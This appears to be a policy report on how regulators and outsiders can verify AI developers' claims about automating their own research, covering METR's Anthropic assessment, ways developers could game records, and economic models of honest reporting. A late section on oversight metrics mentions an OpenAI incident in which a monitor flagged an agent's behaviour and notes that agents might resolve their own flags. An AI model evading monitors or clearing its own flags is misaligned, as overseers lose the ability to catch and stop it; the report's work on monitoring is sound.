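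Changes in the other data should match a claimed rise in automation in timing as well as size. Spending on agents should rise first, while benchmark scores may take months to improve because the developer has to build the new ideas into a model and train it. If a developer's reported automation share jumps over six months while its spending on agents stays flat, the developer should be able to explain why.

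A combined trend can also speed up when none of its parts does. Todd shows this with revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold yearly rate in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic came to make up more of it. An average over a developer's research teams could speed up in the same way, so it is worth asking for each team's figures.

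### A worked example

Suppose a developer says that its agents do three times as much work as its staff, and its records show that computing for experiments doubled over the same period. If we count the staff's work as 1, total labour has risen from 1 to 4. If labour and computing matter equally, research input has risen by a factor of √4 × √2, or about 2.8. But the developer's models are improving only 1.2 times as fast as before.

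The developer may have inflated its claim, but that can't fully explain a pace of 1.2. The extra computing alone would have raised research input by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, even if the agents had done nothing useful. Something else must be holding progress back, most likely diminishing returns, where each extra unit of input adds less than the one before.

To allow for this, we need to know how steeply returns diminish. Suppose the developer's history suggests that its pace rises with the square root of its research input, so that four times the input gives twice the pace. If the claim is true, the pace should be √2.8, or about 1.7. A pace of 1.2 needs an input of only 1.44, and the extra computing accounts for nearly all of that increase. The agents would have added work worth about 4% of the staff's, not the claimed 300%.

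The next table repeats the calculation with other weights. The last two columns show how much work agents would have to do, as a percentage of the staff's work, to explain a measured pace of 1.2 or 1.6.

| Weight on labour / computing | Research input if the claim is true | Predicted pace | Agents' work that fits a pace of 1.2 | Agents' work that fits a pace of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.6 | None | 355% |
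| 0.5 / 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 4% | 228% |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 25% | 185% |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 39% | 163% |

If the measured pace is 1.2, the claim of 300% fails whatever weights we give computing and labour. If it is 1.6, the verdict depends on the weights. The developer understated its agents' work if its research depends mostly on computing, and overstated it considerably if its research depends mostly on labour.

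The table also assumes that the developer could have kept up its old pace without any growth in research input, which may be badly wrong. Suppose the comparison covers one year, and the developer had needed to double its input every year just to keep its pace steady because the easy improvements were gone. Only a factor of 1.4 of the 2.8-fold rise would then be left to increase the pace. The square root of 1.4 is about 1.2, which matches the increase we measured, so the claim could be true. Before accusing anyone of inflating a figure, we should find out how fast the developer's inputs grew in the years when its pace was steady.

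The same method can expose a figure that is too low, sometimes with fewer assumptions. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its agents add only 10% to its staff's work, but its pace of progress has risen 1.9-fold while its computing for experiments has doubled. With equal weights and no diminishing returns, labour must have risen by a factor of (1.9 / √2)², or about 1.8, so something has added about 80% to the staff's work. Any diminishing returns would widen the gap between this and the reported 10%. The developer might have hired more people or found a much better training method, but it should be able to show which.

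### How night-time lights exposed inflated growth figures

Economists have used this kind of check on governments, whose figures are also hard for outsiders to verify. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Luis Martínez, 2022) compares countries' official economic growth with satellite measurements of their lights at night. Richer places tend to use more light, and a government that exaggerates its growth has little reason to increase its lighting to match.

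Martínez used data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 to test whether the rise in reported GDP for a given rise in brightness at night depended on how free a country was. He did not assume that brightness reveals a country's true income. If every government reported equally honestly, and their economies had no other relevant differences, the relationship should have been about the same everywhere. But for the same increase in light, more authoritarian governments reported more growth. He estimated that autocracies overstated their yearly growth by as much as 35%, which would turn true growth of 4% into reported growth of 5.4%.

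Martínez tested many innocent explanations for the gap, such as different industries or different patterns of electrification, and none accounted for it. He also found that the gap was larger where governments had more to gain from exaggerating or faced weaker checks. For example, poor countries can qualify for cheap development loans only while their reported income is low, and the exaggeration showed up after countries had lost their eligibility. This closely parallels the situation of a developer whose reasons to report a high or low figure change when a trigger is reached.

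The method works well for groups of countries but is less reliable for any single one. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, for example, used night-time lights to assess China's official growth figures and concluded that they might be too low. Martínez had up to about 4,000 yearly observations, whereas only a handful of companies publish automation figures. If more developers published them, we could test whether those preparing a share sale report more automation for the same growth in agent computing. For now, checking a single developer requires much better data about that developer.

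Outsiders can also look for AI's effects in data that no developer controls, which is hard for one company to manipulate. In August 2026, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. Because such records reflect everyone's use of AI, outsiders can learn little from them about automation inside a particular company.

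### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most thorough public check of this kind on a developer. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens from Anthropic, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

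Anthropic shared most of the kinds of records this check needs. METR's summary of them, which thezvi reproduces, includes training compute, headcount, spending on agents over time, merged code, staff surveys by team and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, though not about the most sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information altogether.

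The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This kind of index estimates model capability and benchmark difficulty together, so models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on one scale. METR found that Anthropic's scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. According to The Indian Express, this implies that the company made roughly two years' worth of progress at its earlier pace in one year.

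METR's overall judgement draws on more than this index. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but says it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That range is wider than the index's statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.8, presumably because it also reflects doubts about whether the index measures the right thing.

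#### Was it computing, or AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute may still have grown. If a company quadruples its training compute every year, both before and after a given date, that growth contributes to progress throughout but can't explain why progress sped up on that date.

This finding may not fully answer Toby Ord's objection that Mythos, with its much bigger training run, was a one-off jump, because a steady trend over several years can still include one unusually large step. Outsiders would need to know how much compute went into each of Anthropic's models to settle the matter, and they don't have that information.

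METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, and describes this estimate as very uncertain. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and The Indian Express reports that METR thinks AI's contribution has grown since. The 80% may therefore be too high for the year as a whole.

A new training method is one of the main alternative explanations for faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Progress can therefore speed up a lot without AI having done the research. But reasoning models were already in wide use before October 2025, so METR's baseline includes some of the progress they brought, and they are a weaker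 explanation for a later acceleration.

The public case for AI as the main cause therefore rests largely on ruling out other causes, along with what staff told METR. Staff said AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and makes few fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw some signs that this may change soon.

#### Why METR discounted the twelvefold estimates

The most dramatic numbers in the assessment came from Slack polls in which staff put their own uplift at about 12 on average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered them with little effort and a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company. Redwood Research had raised a similar concern about Anthropic's earlier fourfold estimate by asking the company how long people had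 spent answering.

We can learn little from comparing the polls with the benchmarks, as the method from the worked example shows. If all research labour became 12 times as productive while computing stayed the same, weighting the two equally would give a rise in research input of √12, or about 3.5. If pace rises in proportion to research input, this is far above METR's 1.9 and the polls look inflated. But if pace rises only with the square root of research input, 3.5 becomes 1.9 and the polls look accurate. Nobody has established which assumption is right for Anthropic.

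The rise in the polls from about 6 to 12 doesn't show whether the claim is true either. With equal weights on labour and compute and square-root returns, doubling labour would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast, and noise in a few months of benchmark scores could easily hide a change of that size.

#### Why the estimate could be too high or too low

AECI mainly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at messier work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make its recent pace look faster. METR also worried that it might be giving too little weight to causes other than AI.

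There are also reasons to think the estimate is too low. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of the opening of METR's report, lists evidence that some growth rates have risen further recently and that growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

METR gave two possible explanations for why its estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes models from every developer. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's older models were, so that part of the later rise in scores did not reflect real improvement. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The first explanation would make 1.9 too high, while the second gives us some reason to distrust the 1.4.

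METR also looked for obstacles that could slow Anthropic down over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or compute, and found no evidence of significant ones. METR isn't confident in this finding, because its understanding of the obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information.

#### Disagreement, redactions and criticism

Most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the project concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, according to Brinsa, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit the evidence together. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which surprised thezvi, who thought it was obvious. The conclusion is a little more credible because the researchers changed their minds in response to the evidence.

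METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material.

This arrangement made it hard for Anthropic to change the headline conclusion by editing the report, but it left outsiders unable to check how METR reached that conclusion. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and ETV Bharat quotes him as calling this "a tradeoff". METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

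Brinsa complains that the public got "the verdict without the evidence". thezvi praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but would have preferred fewer redactions, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena would let lawmakers see the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's rivals, if they kept it confidential.

Readers who ignore METR's judgement have only a benchmark trend, which gives anything from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions. Those who trust METR can reasonably give "about twice" more weight than the published evidence would justify, because METR saw much more than it could publish. Either way, the assessment tests Anthropic's pace of progress much better than it tests how much of the research AI does, because a company could double its pace with AI leading 10% of the work or 50%.

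### How a developer could game the checking data

Once developers know which records outsiders use to check their claims, they have a reason to shape those records too. There is no evidence that any developer has done this, and most of the changes below also have ordinary business reasons.

A developer can easily change its headcount by using contractors. If a developer with 1,000 researchers moves 200 of them to an outside firm, which sends them back to do the same jobs, output per employee rises by 25% and the developer appears to be replacing people with AI. A developer that wants to look less automated could do the reverse by hiring its data-labelling contractors as employees and calling them research staff. Total hours worked or total labour spending, counting contractors, would be a better measure than headcount.

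A developer would struggle to hide the total amount of computing it uses, because suppliers bill it and its data centres use a lot of electricity. But the developer largely chooses how to label that computing. An agent that tests a new training method could count as research, product development or safety work, so the developer's published share of computing for safety depends on these choices. An auditor can at least require that the categories add up to the total on the bills, then trace a random sample of jobs back to the teams that ran them.

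Labels can also hide a shift between experiments and final training runs. In the worked example, a developer that relabels half of its experiments as "training" appears not to have increased its experiment compute. With equal weights, the claim then implies that research input rose by a factor of 2 instead of 2.8, which makes slow progress look less suspicious.

Withholding models can make a developer's measured progress look slower or faster than it is. A developer that wants to appear slow can keep its best models unreleased, while one that is about to sell shares can save up several improvements and release them together. Anthropic's unreleased models visibly changed METR's estimate, and METR knew about them only because the company shared their scores. A developer could help reviewers account for withheld models by giving them a list of every large training run it has completed, with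 dates and scores.

A developer can also change its apparent acceleration, without changing its current results, by choosing which old models to disclose. The models METR identified include an unreleased one from 2022. Suppose a developer's public models rose from 100 to 128 points over two years, or 14 points a year, and then gained 28 points in the following year, doubling the pace. If an unreleased model had already reached 106 points at the start, the earlier rate was only 11 points a year, and the pace has risen about 2.5-fold.

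Benchmark results are the hardest record to protect, because the developer trains the models being tested. If test questions or close copies get into the training data, scores rise without a matching rise in ability. This can happen by accident, since people post questions and answers online. A developer that wants a lower score could instead give its model less time or fewer tools during the test. Reviewers can guard against both by running some tests themselves, with questions the developer has never seen. If a new model gains 15 points on old public questions but only 5 on new ones of similar difficulty, most of its apparent progress probably came from familiarity with the test.

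## When a regulator can rely on a developer's own report

Most regulators will know far less about a developer's research than METR learned in eleven weeks at Anthropic. A regulator typically receives a figure from the developer and can pay someone to check it. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, because the principal (the regulator) relies on an agent (the developer) who has better information and different interests.

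Suppose a developer must delay its next training run once its acceleration reaches 2. It knows its own research better than anyone else, and it would gain $500 million by avoiding the delay. Economists have several models of when an agent in this position will report honestly, but each relies on an important assumption that is doubtful for AI research.

### When silence is informative

If reporting is voluntary, a regulator may still learn something from a developer's silence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why in separate papers in 1981. Suppose five developers have automation shares of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. Each wants the regulator to think its share is low, and each can either prove its figure or stay silent.

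If all five stay silent, the regulator assumes the average, 30%, for each of them. The developers at 10% and 20% would do better to publish. The other three average 40%, so the developer at 30% publishes too. The last two average 45%, so the one at 40% publishes, and the regulator can work out that the only silent developer is at 50%. Economists call this process unravelling.

Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that a firm may be silent because it has nothing to disclose. Suppose there are five more developers that have never measured their shares, which also average 30%. If the developers at 40% and 50% stay silent too, the silent group averages (5 × 30 + 40 + 50) / 7, or about 34%. Those two developers look better than they would if they published, while the developer at 30% still prefers to publish, so the unravelling stops there.

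Dye's version is closer to AI research. Many developers may not have a reliable automation figure, and one that expects an awkward result can avoid measuring it. A developer also can't prove much with a figure whose definition it chose. Silence is harder to interpret when investors would also see the figure, because the developer could be hiding a high figure from the regulator or a low one from investors.

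Disclosure itself can also be costly. Banks must hold more capital when they report more risk, and *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) gives this as one reason why unravelling fails among them.

A legal duty to report solves only part of this problem. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces a California law that requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law doesn't require them to report an automation figure.

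### Which reports to check

Robert Townsend's 1979 model of costly checking concerns a lender who can't see how well a borrower's business has done without paying for an inspection. In the best simple contract, the borrower owes a fixed amount, and the lender inspects only when the borrower claims it can't pay. The borrower then gains nothing by inventing losses, and the lender saves the cost of inspecting borrowers who pay.

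By the same logic, a regulator worried about understatement can accept any report of 2 or more, since a developer has little reason to overstate its figure when doing so brings costly duties. The regulator should check only reports below 2. If four of five developers report figures below 2 and each check costs $5 million, the regulator spends $20 million.

Developers must also believe that the checks will happen. If everyone reports honestly, the checks find nothing, and lawmakers may stop funding them. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) uses a game-theoretic model in which regulators pay to audit properly and benefit when they catch unsafe behaviour. That model and a similar one in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) also consider regulators whose funding rises as more people use AI, for example through a tax on AI products. Such a regulator can afford more checks as the industry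 grows, but may also be reluctant to publish findings that would slow that growth.

Unlike Townsend's lender, who learns the truth by paying for an inspection, a regulator who pays to check an acceleration figure might not learn whether it is true. METR's assessment of Anthropic took roughly half a year of one person's time, which is cheap compared with a $500 million gain. But the assessment's statistical interval was so wide that a regulator who had received a report of 1.8 could have paid for the same work and still not known whether the developer had crossed the trigger.

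Some claims are easier to check because an inspector can sample the work. Suppose a developer says that AI leads no more than 25% of its tasks. The inspector starts with an imaginary stake of $1 and draws tasks at random. She multiplies the stake by 1.75 if AI led the task and by 0.75 if it didn't. If the claim is true, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. If AI led 12 of the first 24 tasks drawn, the stake is about $26, which is strong evidence against the claim.

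Statisticians call this testing by betting. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) also treats AI regulation as a problem of unequal information and argues that regulators could build workable rules from such tests. The inspector and the developer would still have to agree on what it means for AI to "lead" a task.

### How large a penalty has to be

Gary Becker argued in 1968 that potential offenders weigh what they would gain against the penalty and the chance of getting caught. Honesty pays when

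chance of detection × penalty > gain from the false report.

With a gain of $500 million and a 20% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $500 million / 0.2, or $2.5 billion. If better audits raised the chance to 50%, a penalty of just over $1 billion would be enough. At 5%, it would have to exceed $10 billion.

The fines in current state laws are far below these amounts. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) gives California's maximum as $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, from January 2027. Illinois's law has the same maximums and takes effect on the same day, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a much higher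 maximum for the EU, which is 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is more.

| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain it could deter at a 20% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | $200,000 |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | $200,000 |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | $600,000 |
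| EU, for a developer with $40 billion of turnover | $1.2 billion | $240 million |

In the three states, one maximum fine couldn't offset a $500 million gain even if detection were certain. At a 20% chance of detection, the fine would have to be $2.5 billion. California would need to prove about 2,500 violations to reach that amount, and the EU's maximum would reach it only for a developer with a turnover of at least about $83 billion. The EU uses the previous year's turnover, so if a developer's revenue has since quadrupled, its cap is a quarter of what it would be based on current revenue.

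Lawmakers considered larger penalties. Amendments cut California's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York also reduced its maximums, which had been $10 million and $30 million. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped fines at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model trained with $2 billion of computing, the first fine could have been $200 million. At a 20% chance of detection, that fine would have deterred gains of up to $40 million.

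The state laws remain in force for now. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported on 29 November that the main federal attempts to override them had not been statutes. The sponsors of the pending FRONTIER Act are rewriting it so that more protective state rules would survive.

A false automation figure might not break these laws. California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer is following its own safety framework. Under that ban, the figure would probably matter only if the developer used it to support such a statement, for example that it had not crossed a threshold. The EU can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

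A developer's share price might also fall if it is caught misreporting. Even a small fall could cost shareholders more than a $2.5 billion fine, which is less than 0.2% of $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at its offer price. But the price might not fall, because investors may be pleased to learn that a company's research was more automated than it had admitted. A regulator with the power to order delays could impose a more dependable penalty. If each week of delay costs the same and the chance of detection is 20%, a developer that avoided six weeks of delay should face more than 30 weeks if caught.

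Becker's condition requires a larger penalty when investigators can mistake an honest report for a false one. Suppose they penalise 20% of false reports and 5% of honest ones. Lying then raises the chance of a penalty by only 15 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed $500 million / 0.15, or about $3.3 billion. At that penalty, an honest developer's expected loss from mistaken penalties would be about $167 million. California reduces this risk by exempting good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. The exemption could also protect a developer that prepared a plausible defence of a figure it knew was too low.

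Penalties can also fail because they apply to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for customers. A weak minimum standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe, because the first company can then spend less on safety. The paper's analysis includes strict penalties for non-compliance, so it assumes that the regulator can recognise non-compliance when it occurs, and doing so is the main difficulty with automation figures.

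### Lower penalties for developers that come forward

In 1994, Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell added self-reporting to Becker's model. Suppose an offender has a 20% chance of paying $2.5 billion, an expected cost of $500 million. If the regulator lets anyone who confesses pay $490 million instead, the offender should confess. The offence is almost as unattractive as before, and the regulator no longer has to investigate the people who confess.

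A regulator could use the same idea to encourage corrections. Suppose a developer reports 1.8 in January and realises in April that the figure was really 2.2. If it corrects the report, it must pay a reduced fine and accept the $500 million delay. If getting caught would cost it a total of $3 billion, and the chance is still 20%, staying quiet has an expected cost of $600 million. The developer should therefore come forward if the reduced fine is below $100 million.

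California's maximum fine is too small for leniency to encourage self-reporting. At a 20% chance of detection, a developer that stays quiet can expect to pay $200,000 in fines on average, so even a complete amnesty wouldn't persuade it to accept a delay costing $500 million. New York's penalty clause bases the fine on the severity of the violation and has no explicit reduction for self-reporting. The EU must consider how long an infringement lasted when setting a fine, which gives a developer some reason to correct a mistake quickly.

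Kaplow and Shavell assume that offenders know what they have done, but a developer whose estimate has a wide margin of error may not know whether it has a violation to report. Its staff may also disagree, as METR's and Anthropic's researchers did about when Anthropic crossed its threshold.

The model also doesn't account for offenders who value money now more than money later. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) raises this problem for banks that need capital urgently. Developers preparing a share sale or trying to overtake a rival could be in a similar position. If a developer expects to earn 50% a year on money it has today and would pay any fine two years later, the $2.5 billion penalty would have to rise to about $5.6 billion (2.5 × 1.5²).

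### When investors see the same figure

Farrell and Gibbons's model of two audiences suggests that a regulator can trust a figure more when investors also see it. The regulator may then need a smaller penalty. Suppose the developer is selling $80 billion of shares, roughly what Anthropic raised, and publishing a lower figure would reduce the price by 0.5%. The developer would lose $400 million on the share sale, so its net gain from understating would fall from $500 million to $100 million. With a 20% chance of detection, the penalty would then need to exceed only $500 million.

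If the lower figure reduced the price by 1%, the developer would lose $800 million and have no reason to understate its automation. It might overstate it instead to please investors, even if that meant taking on safety duties early. These price effects are invented, and nobody appears to have measured how much more investors pay for a higher automation figure.

The developer can avoid this conflict by telling investors what share of its code AI writes and telling the regulator how much AI speeds up its research. It can also give them figures for different dates, or cover the whole company in one figure and only the work on a single model in the other. The regulator can catch a contradiction only if both figures measure the same quantity for the same work over the same period.

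Confidential reporting weakens the effect further. California exempts developers' summaries of internal-use risk from its public records law. Officials can compare a summary with a prospectus, but investors can't, so a developer could give the state a low figure without disappointing the people buying its shares. But a developer that redacts a document the law requires it to publish must keep the unredacted information for five years, which helps later investigators.

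Journalists and other outsiders could also make the comparison. *Media and responsible AI governance* includes commentators who can pay to find out what a developer or regulator has done. In practice, money alone wouldn't get them the developer's internal figures.

### How banks reported their own risk

Bank regulation offers the best evidence on what companies do when their own estimates determine how strictly a regulator treats them. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses, and riskier loans require more of it. Under international rules called Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, banks could use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed.

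Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the German banks that chose this option. They were only 45 of 1,603 banks, but they made about half of the loans in the data. Supervisors approved their models one group of loans at a time, so for several years a firm could have a loan from one bank whose estimate affected that bank's capital requirement and a loan from another bank whose estimate did not. Both banks were estimating the chance that the firm would default within a year.

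For the same firm in the same year, banks' estimates of default rates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital requirements than when they didn't. This was enough to reduce the capital requirement by about 12.5% to 17.5%. If regulators had used actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates, the requirement for all such loans would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher.

Banks understated risk most where they gained most from doing so. The understatement was greater at banks that were short of capital, at banks where lending was a large part of the business, and for loans to apparently safe firms, where a small reduction in estimated risk saved the most capital. Banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, which suggests they knew these loans were risky.

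Behn and colleagues say their paper is not about outright fraud. Banks didn't lower their estimate for an existing borrower when a loan moved to the new system. The estimates were worst for loans issued after the change, which suggests the models became less accurate once capital depended on them. This happened even though banks had to use a model for at least three years before supervisors would approve it, and then revalidate it every year.

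In *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos compared fifteen US banks that held shares of the same large loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. Their estimates of the chance of default were up to one percentage point lower, enough to change the risk counted towards a typical loan's capital requirement by 33%. Slides with the same title give a maximum effect of 20%. The understatement was greatest for large loans, risky borrowers and private companies, about which outsiders know less.

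Two findings by Plosser and Santos count against the innocent explanation that banks with little capital are less cautious. The pattern remained after they allowed for lasting differences between banks, and the estimates of banks with less capital were worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged. However, understatement may not be widespread. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found large disagreements among nine big American banks, but only a few had estimates of default that were consistently high or low.

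Begley and colleagues studied trading instead of loans. Large banks report the daily trading loss they expect to exceed on only one day in 100, or about 0.63 days a quarter. Across 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013, banks exceeded their reported level on an average of 0.54 days, close to what honest, accurate reporting would produce. But when a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it exceeded its reported level on an extra 1.17 days in the following quarter. The effect was stronger during financial crises.

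Regulators classified banks by how many of these days they had in a year, and banks with five or more faced closer scrutiny and higher capital requirements. Banks just above this cut-off had almost five times as many such days in the next quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues argue that banks below the cut-off had a strong reason to avoid crossing it, while banks above it already faced much of the burden. A trigger for AI developers could have a similar effect if the duties stayed the same no matter how far a developer exceeded it.

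Banks can also understate risk through their choice of method. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported risk varied systematically with the simulation method, holding period and amount of past data that banks used. Banks with little capital tended to choose less conservative methods. A developer could similarly choose a favourable baseline or set of weights.

### Where the comparison with banks fails

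The bank studies checked reports against what happened later, namely whether borrowers defaulted and whether trading losses exceeded the reported level. Researchers may never be able to check an automation figure this way, because no later event shows whether AI led 24% or 35% of last year's work. They could therefore find the same amount of understatement much harder to detect among developers.

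Banks also estimated a quantity with a standard definition, and several banks often estimated it for the same borrower. Developers choose among many definitions, and usually nobody else measures the same research. An outside evaluator with access to a developer's records could supply a second estimate. Behn and colleagues found less understatement for the small group of German borrowers with outside credit ratings, possibly because a supervisor could have noticed it more easily.

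Banks could gain from many small understatements because each one reduced the capital they needed, but a developer's figure usually matters only near a trigger. If the trigger is an acceleration of 2, a developer gains nothing from the regulator by reporting 1.2 instead of 1.4, since both are well below it. We should therefore expect less understatement far from a trigger and possibly more just above it.

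Also, a bank's investors and regulators both tend to want low risk. Begley and colleagues note that a bank might understate risk to reassure its lenders as well as to reduce its capital requirement. A developer's investors usually prefer a high automation figure, so showing the same number to investors and the regulator could restrain a developer more than it would restrain a bank. California's law doesn't require developers to show both the same number.

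## Writing reporting rules that are harder to game

Developers don't yet have to report automation figures in any standard form. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, found no systematic reporting on the share of research that is automated, the computing devoted to AI-directed experiments, or how much of models' improvement comes from AI's own ideas. Lawmakers can therefore write the definitions themselves, which matters because most ways of gaming a figure depend on the developer choosing how to define it.

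### Fixing what the figure counts

A rule could begin with a fixed list of research tasks, a definition of each automation level and a fixed total. Suppose AI leads 30 of a developer's 100 tasks and the legal limit is 25%. With a fixed list, the developer can't lower AI's share to 24% by splitting each of 25 human-led tasks in two. However, someone has to revise the list as research changes.

The developer can still choose which category each activity goes in. If the list has an "other" category that doesn't count, moving eight AI-led tasks into it lowers the AI-led share from 30 of 100 tasks to 22 of 92, or 24%. Limiting "other" to five tasks would keep the share at or above 25 of 95, or 26%.

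The rule should also cover every platform and every model, released or not, that the developer, its affiliates or its contractors use for research. Otherwise a developer can report on its best-monitored platform and leave the rest out. Full coverage requires developers to keep logs on small platforms and tell the regulator about secret models. An exemption for platforms with less than 1% of the company's agent computing seems reasonable if it also limits their combined total. Without that limit, a developer with 20 platforms at 0.9% each could leave 18% of its agent computing unreported.

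### Leaving less to choose in the results

If a developer must publish a result for each category of task, it gains nothing from choosing convenient weights for a total. But a small category might contain only one secret project, and rivals could learn something useful from its figure. A developer could also move work between categories. If a trigger applied to AI choosing research questions, for example, the developer might reclassify some of those choices as "experiment design". Published rulings on borderline cases would help, as they do in tax law.

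Developers should report a best estimate, a range, and the probability that the true figure exceeds the trigger. Anthropic's statement in August that its speedup was below two would have been much less reassuring if it had included that probability. Producing a range takes more work, and some staff surveys can't support an honest one.

A developer might give a range so wide that it can hardly be wrong. To catch this, the regulator could ask the developer to re-estimate each period a year later, with more data, and check how often the new estimate falls inside the old range. If the developer reported honest 80% ranges, about 16 of 20 new estimates should fall inside them. If all 20 do, the ranges are probably too wide.

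### Changing a definition in the open

A rule can require a developer that changes a definition to give notice, explain the reason, and publish the old and new figures side by side for the next four quarters. If a new baseline lowers the reported acceleration from 2.1 to 1.7, readers see both numbers, and the rule can base the developer's duties on the higher one until the four quarters end. Calculating both figures takes little extra work if the developer has kept its records.

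A developer could make the old calculation impossible by replacing its logging system, so the rule should require developers to keep the raw data. A developer could also make changes too small to require notice. If the rule ignores changes of less than 5%, five changes of 3% each would lower a figure from 2.2 to about 1.9 without requiring notice. The 5% limit should apply to the combined effect of all changes since the last notice.

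### Measures that are hard to move together

If a developer has to report several related measures, distorting one means distorting the others to match. Agent computing and payroll are useful to report alongside an automation share because they can be checked against suppliers' invoices and tax records. The UK's AI Security Institute made a similar comparison in a letter to the prime minister published on 30 November 2026. According to Inc. Russia, the institute estimated that OpenAI's agent use in September would have cost about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. A claim that agents did very little of OpenAI's research would be hard to reconcile with that estimate. But OpenAI sets those prices, so the comparison would be more reliable in units of computing.

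According to Zvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested measuring progress by the perplexity of its base models over time, which doesn't depend on staff opinions. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a base model has been through only the first, broad stage of training. This measure would miss improvements from later training, which has produced much of the progress in reasoning.

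Pistillo and colleagues propose tests that would be harder to satisfy with paperwork. A company would plant flaws, such as code that secretly lets attackers in, throughout its agents' work and report the share that both AI monitors and human reviewers missed. American airport security does something similar by adding images of fake weapons to screeners' X-ray displays. A company whose staff approve work without reading it should do badly on this test, however many approvals it records. A company could improve its score by planting obvious flaws or warning reviewers, so someone else should choose the flaws and the timing.

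Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to report how long they take to deal with a problem. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run stopped 2.5 hours after that. A company could shorten this time by letting agents resolve flags themselves, so Pistillo and colleagues want it to report those cases separately.

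### The same figure for regulators and investors

To stop developers from showing investors and regulators different figures, a rule could require any automation figure in a prospectus, earnings call or launch announcement to appear in the regulatory filing too, for the same work and period. Developers would also have to show how they get from that figure to the standard one. Some would probably publish less as a result. Others might switch to phrases such as "most of our research", so the rule should also cover claims made in words.

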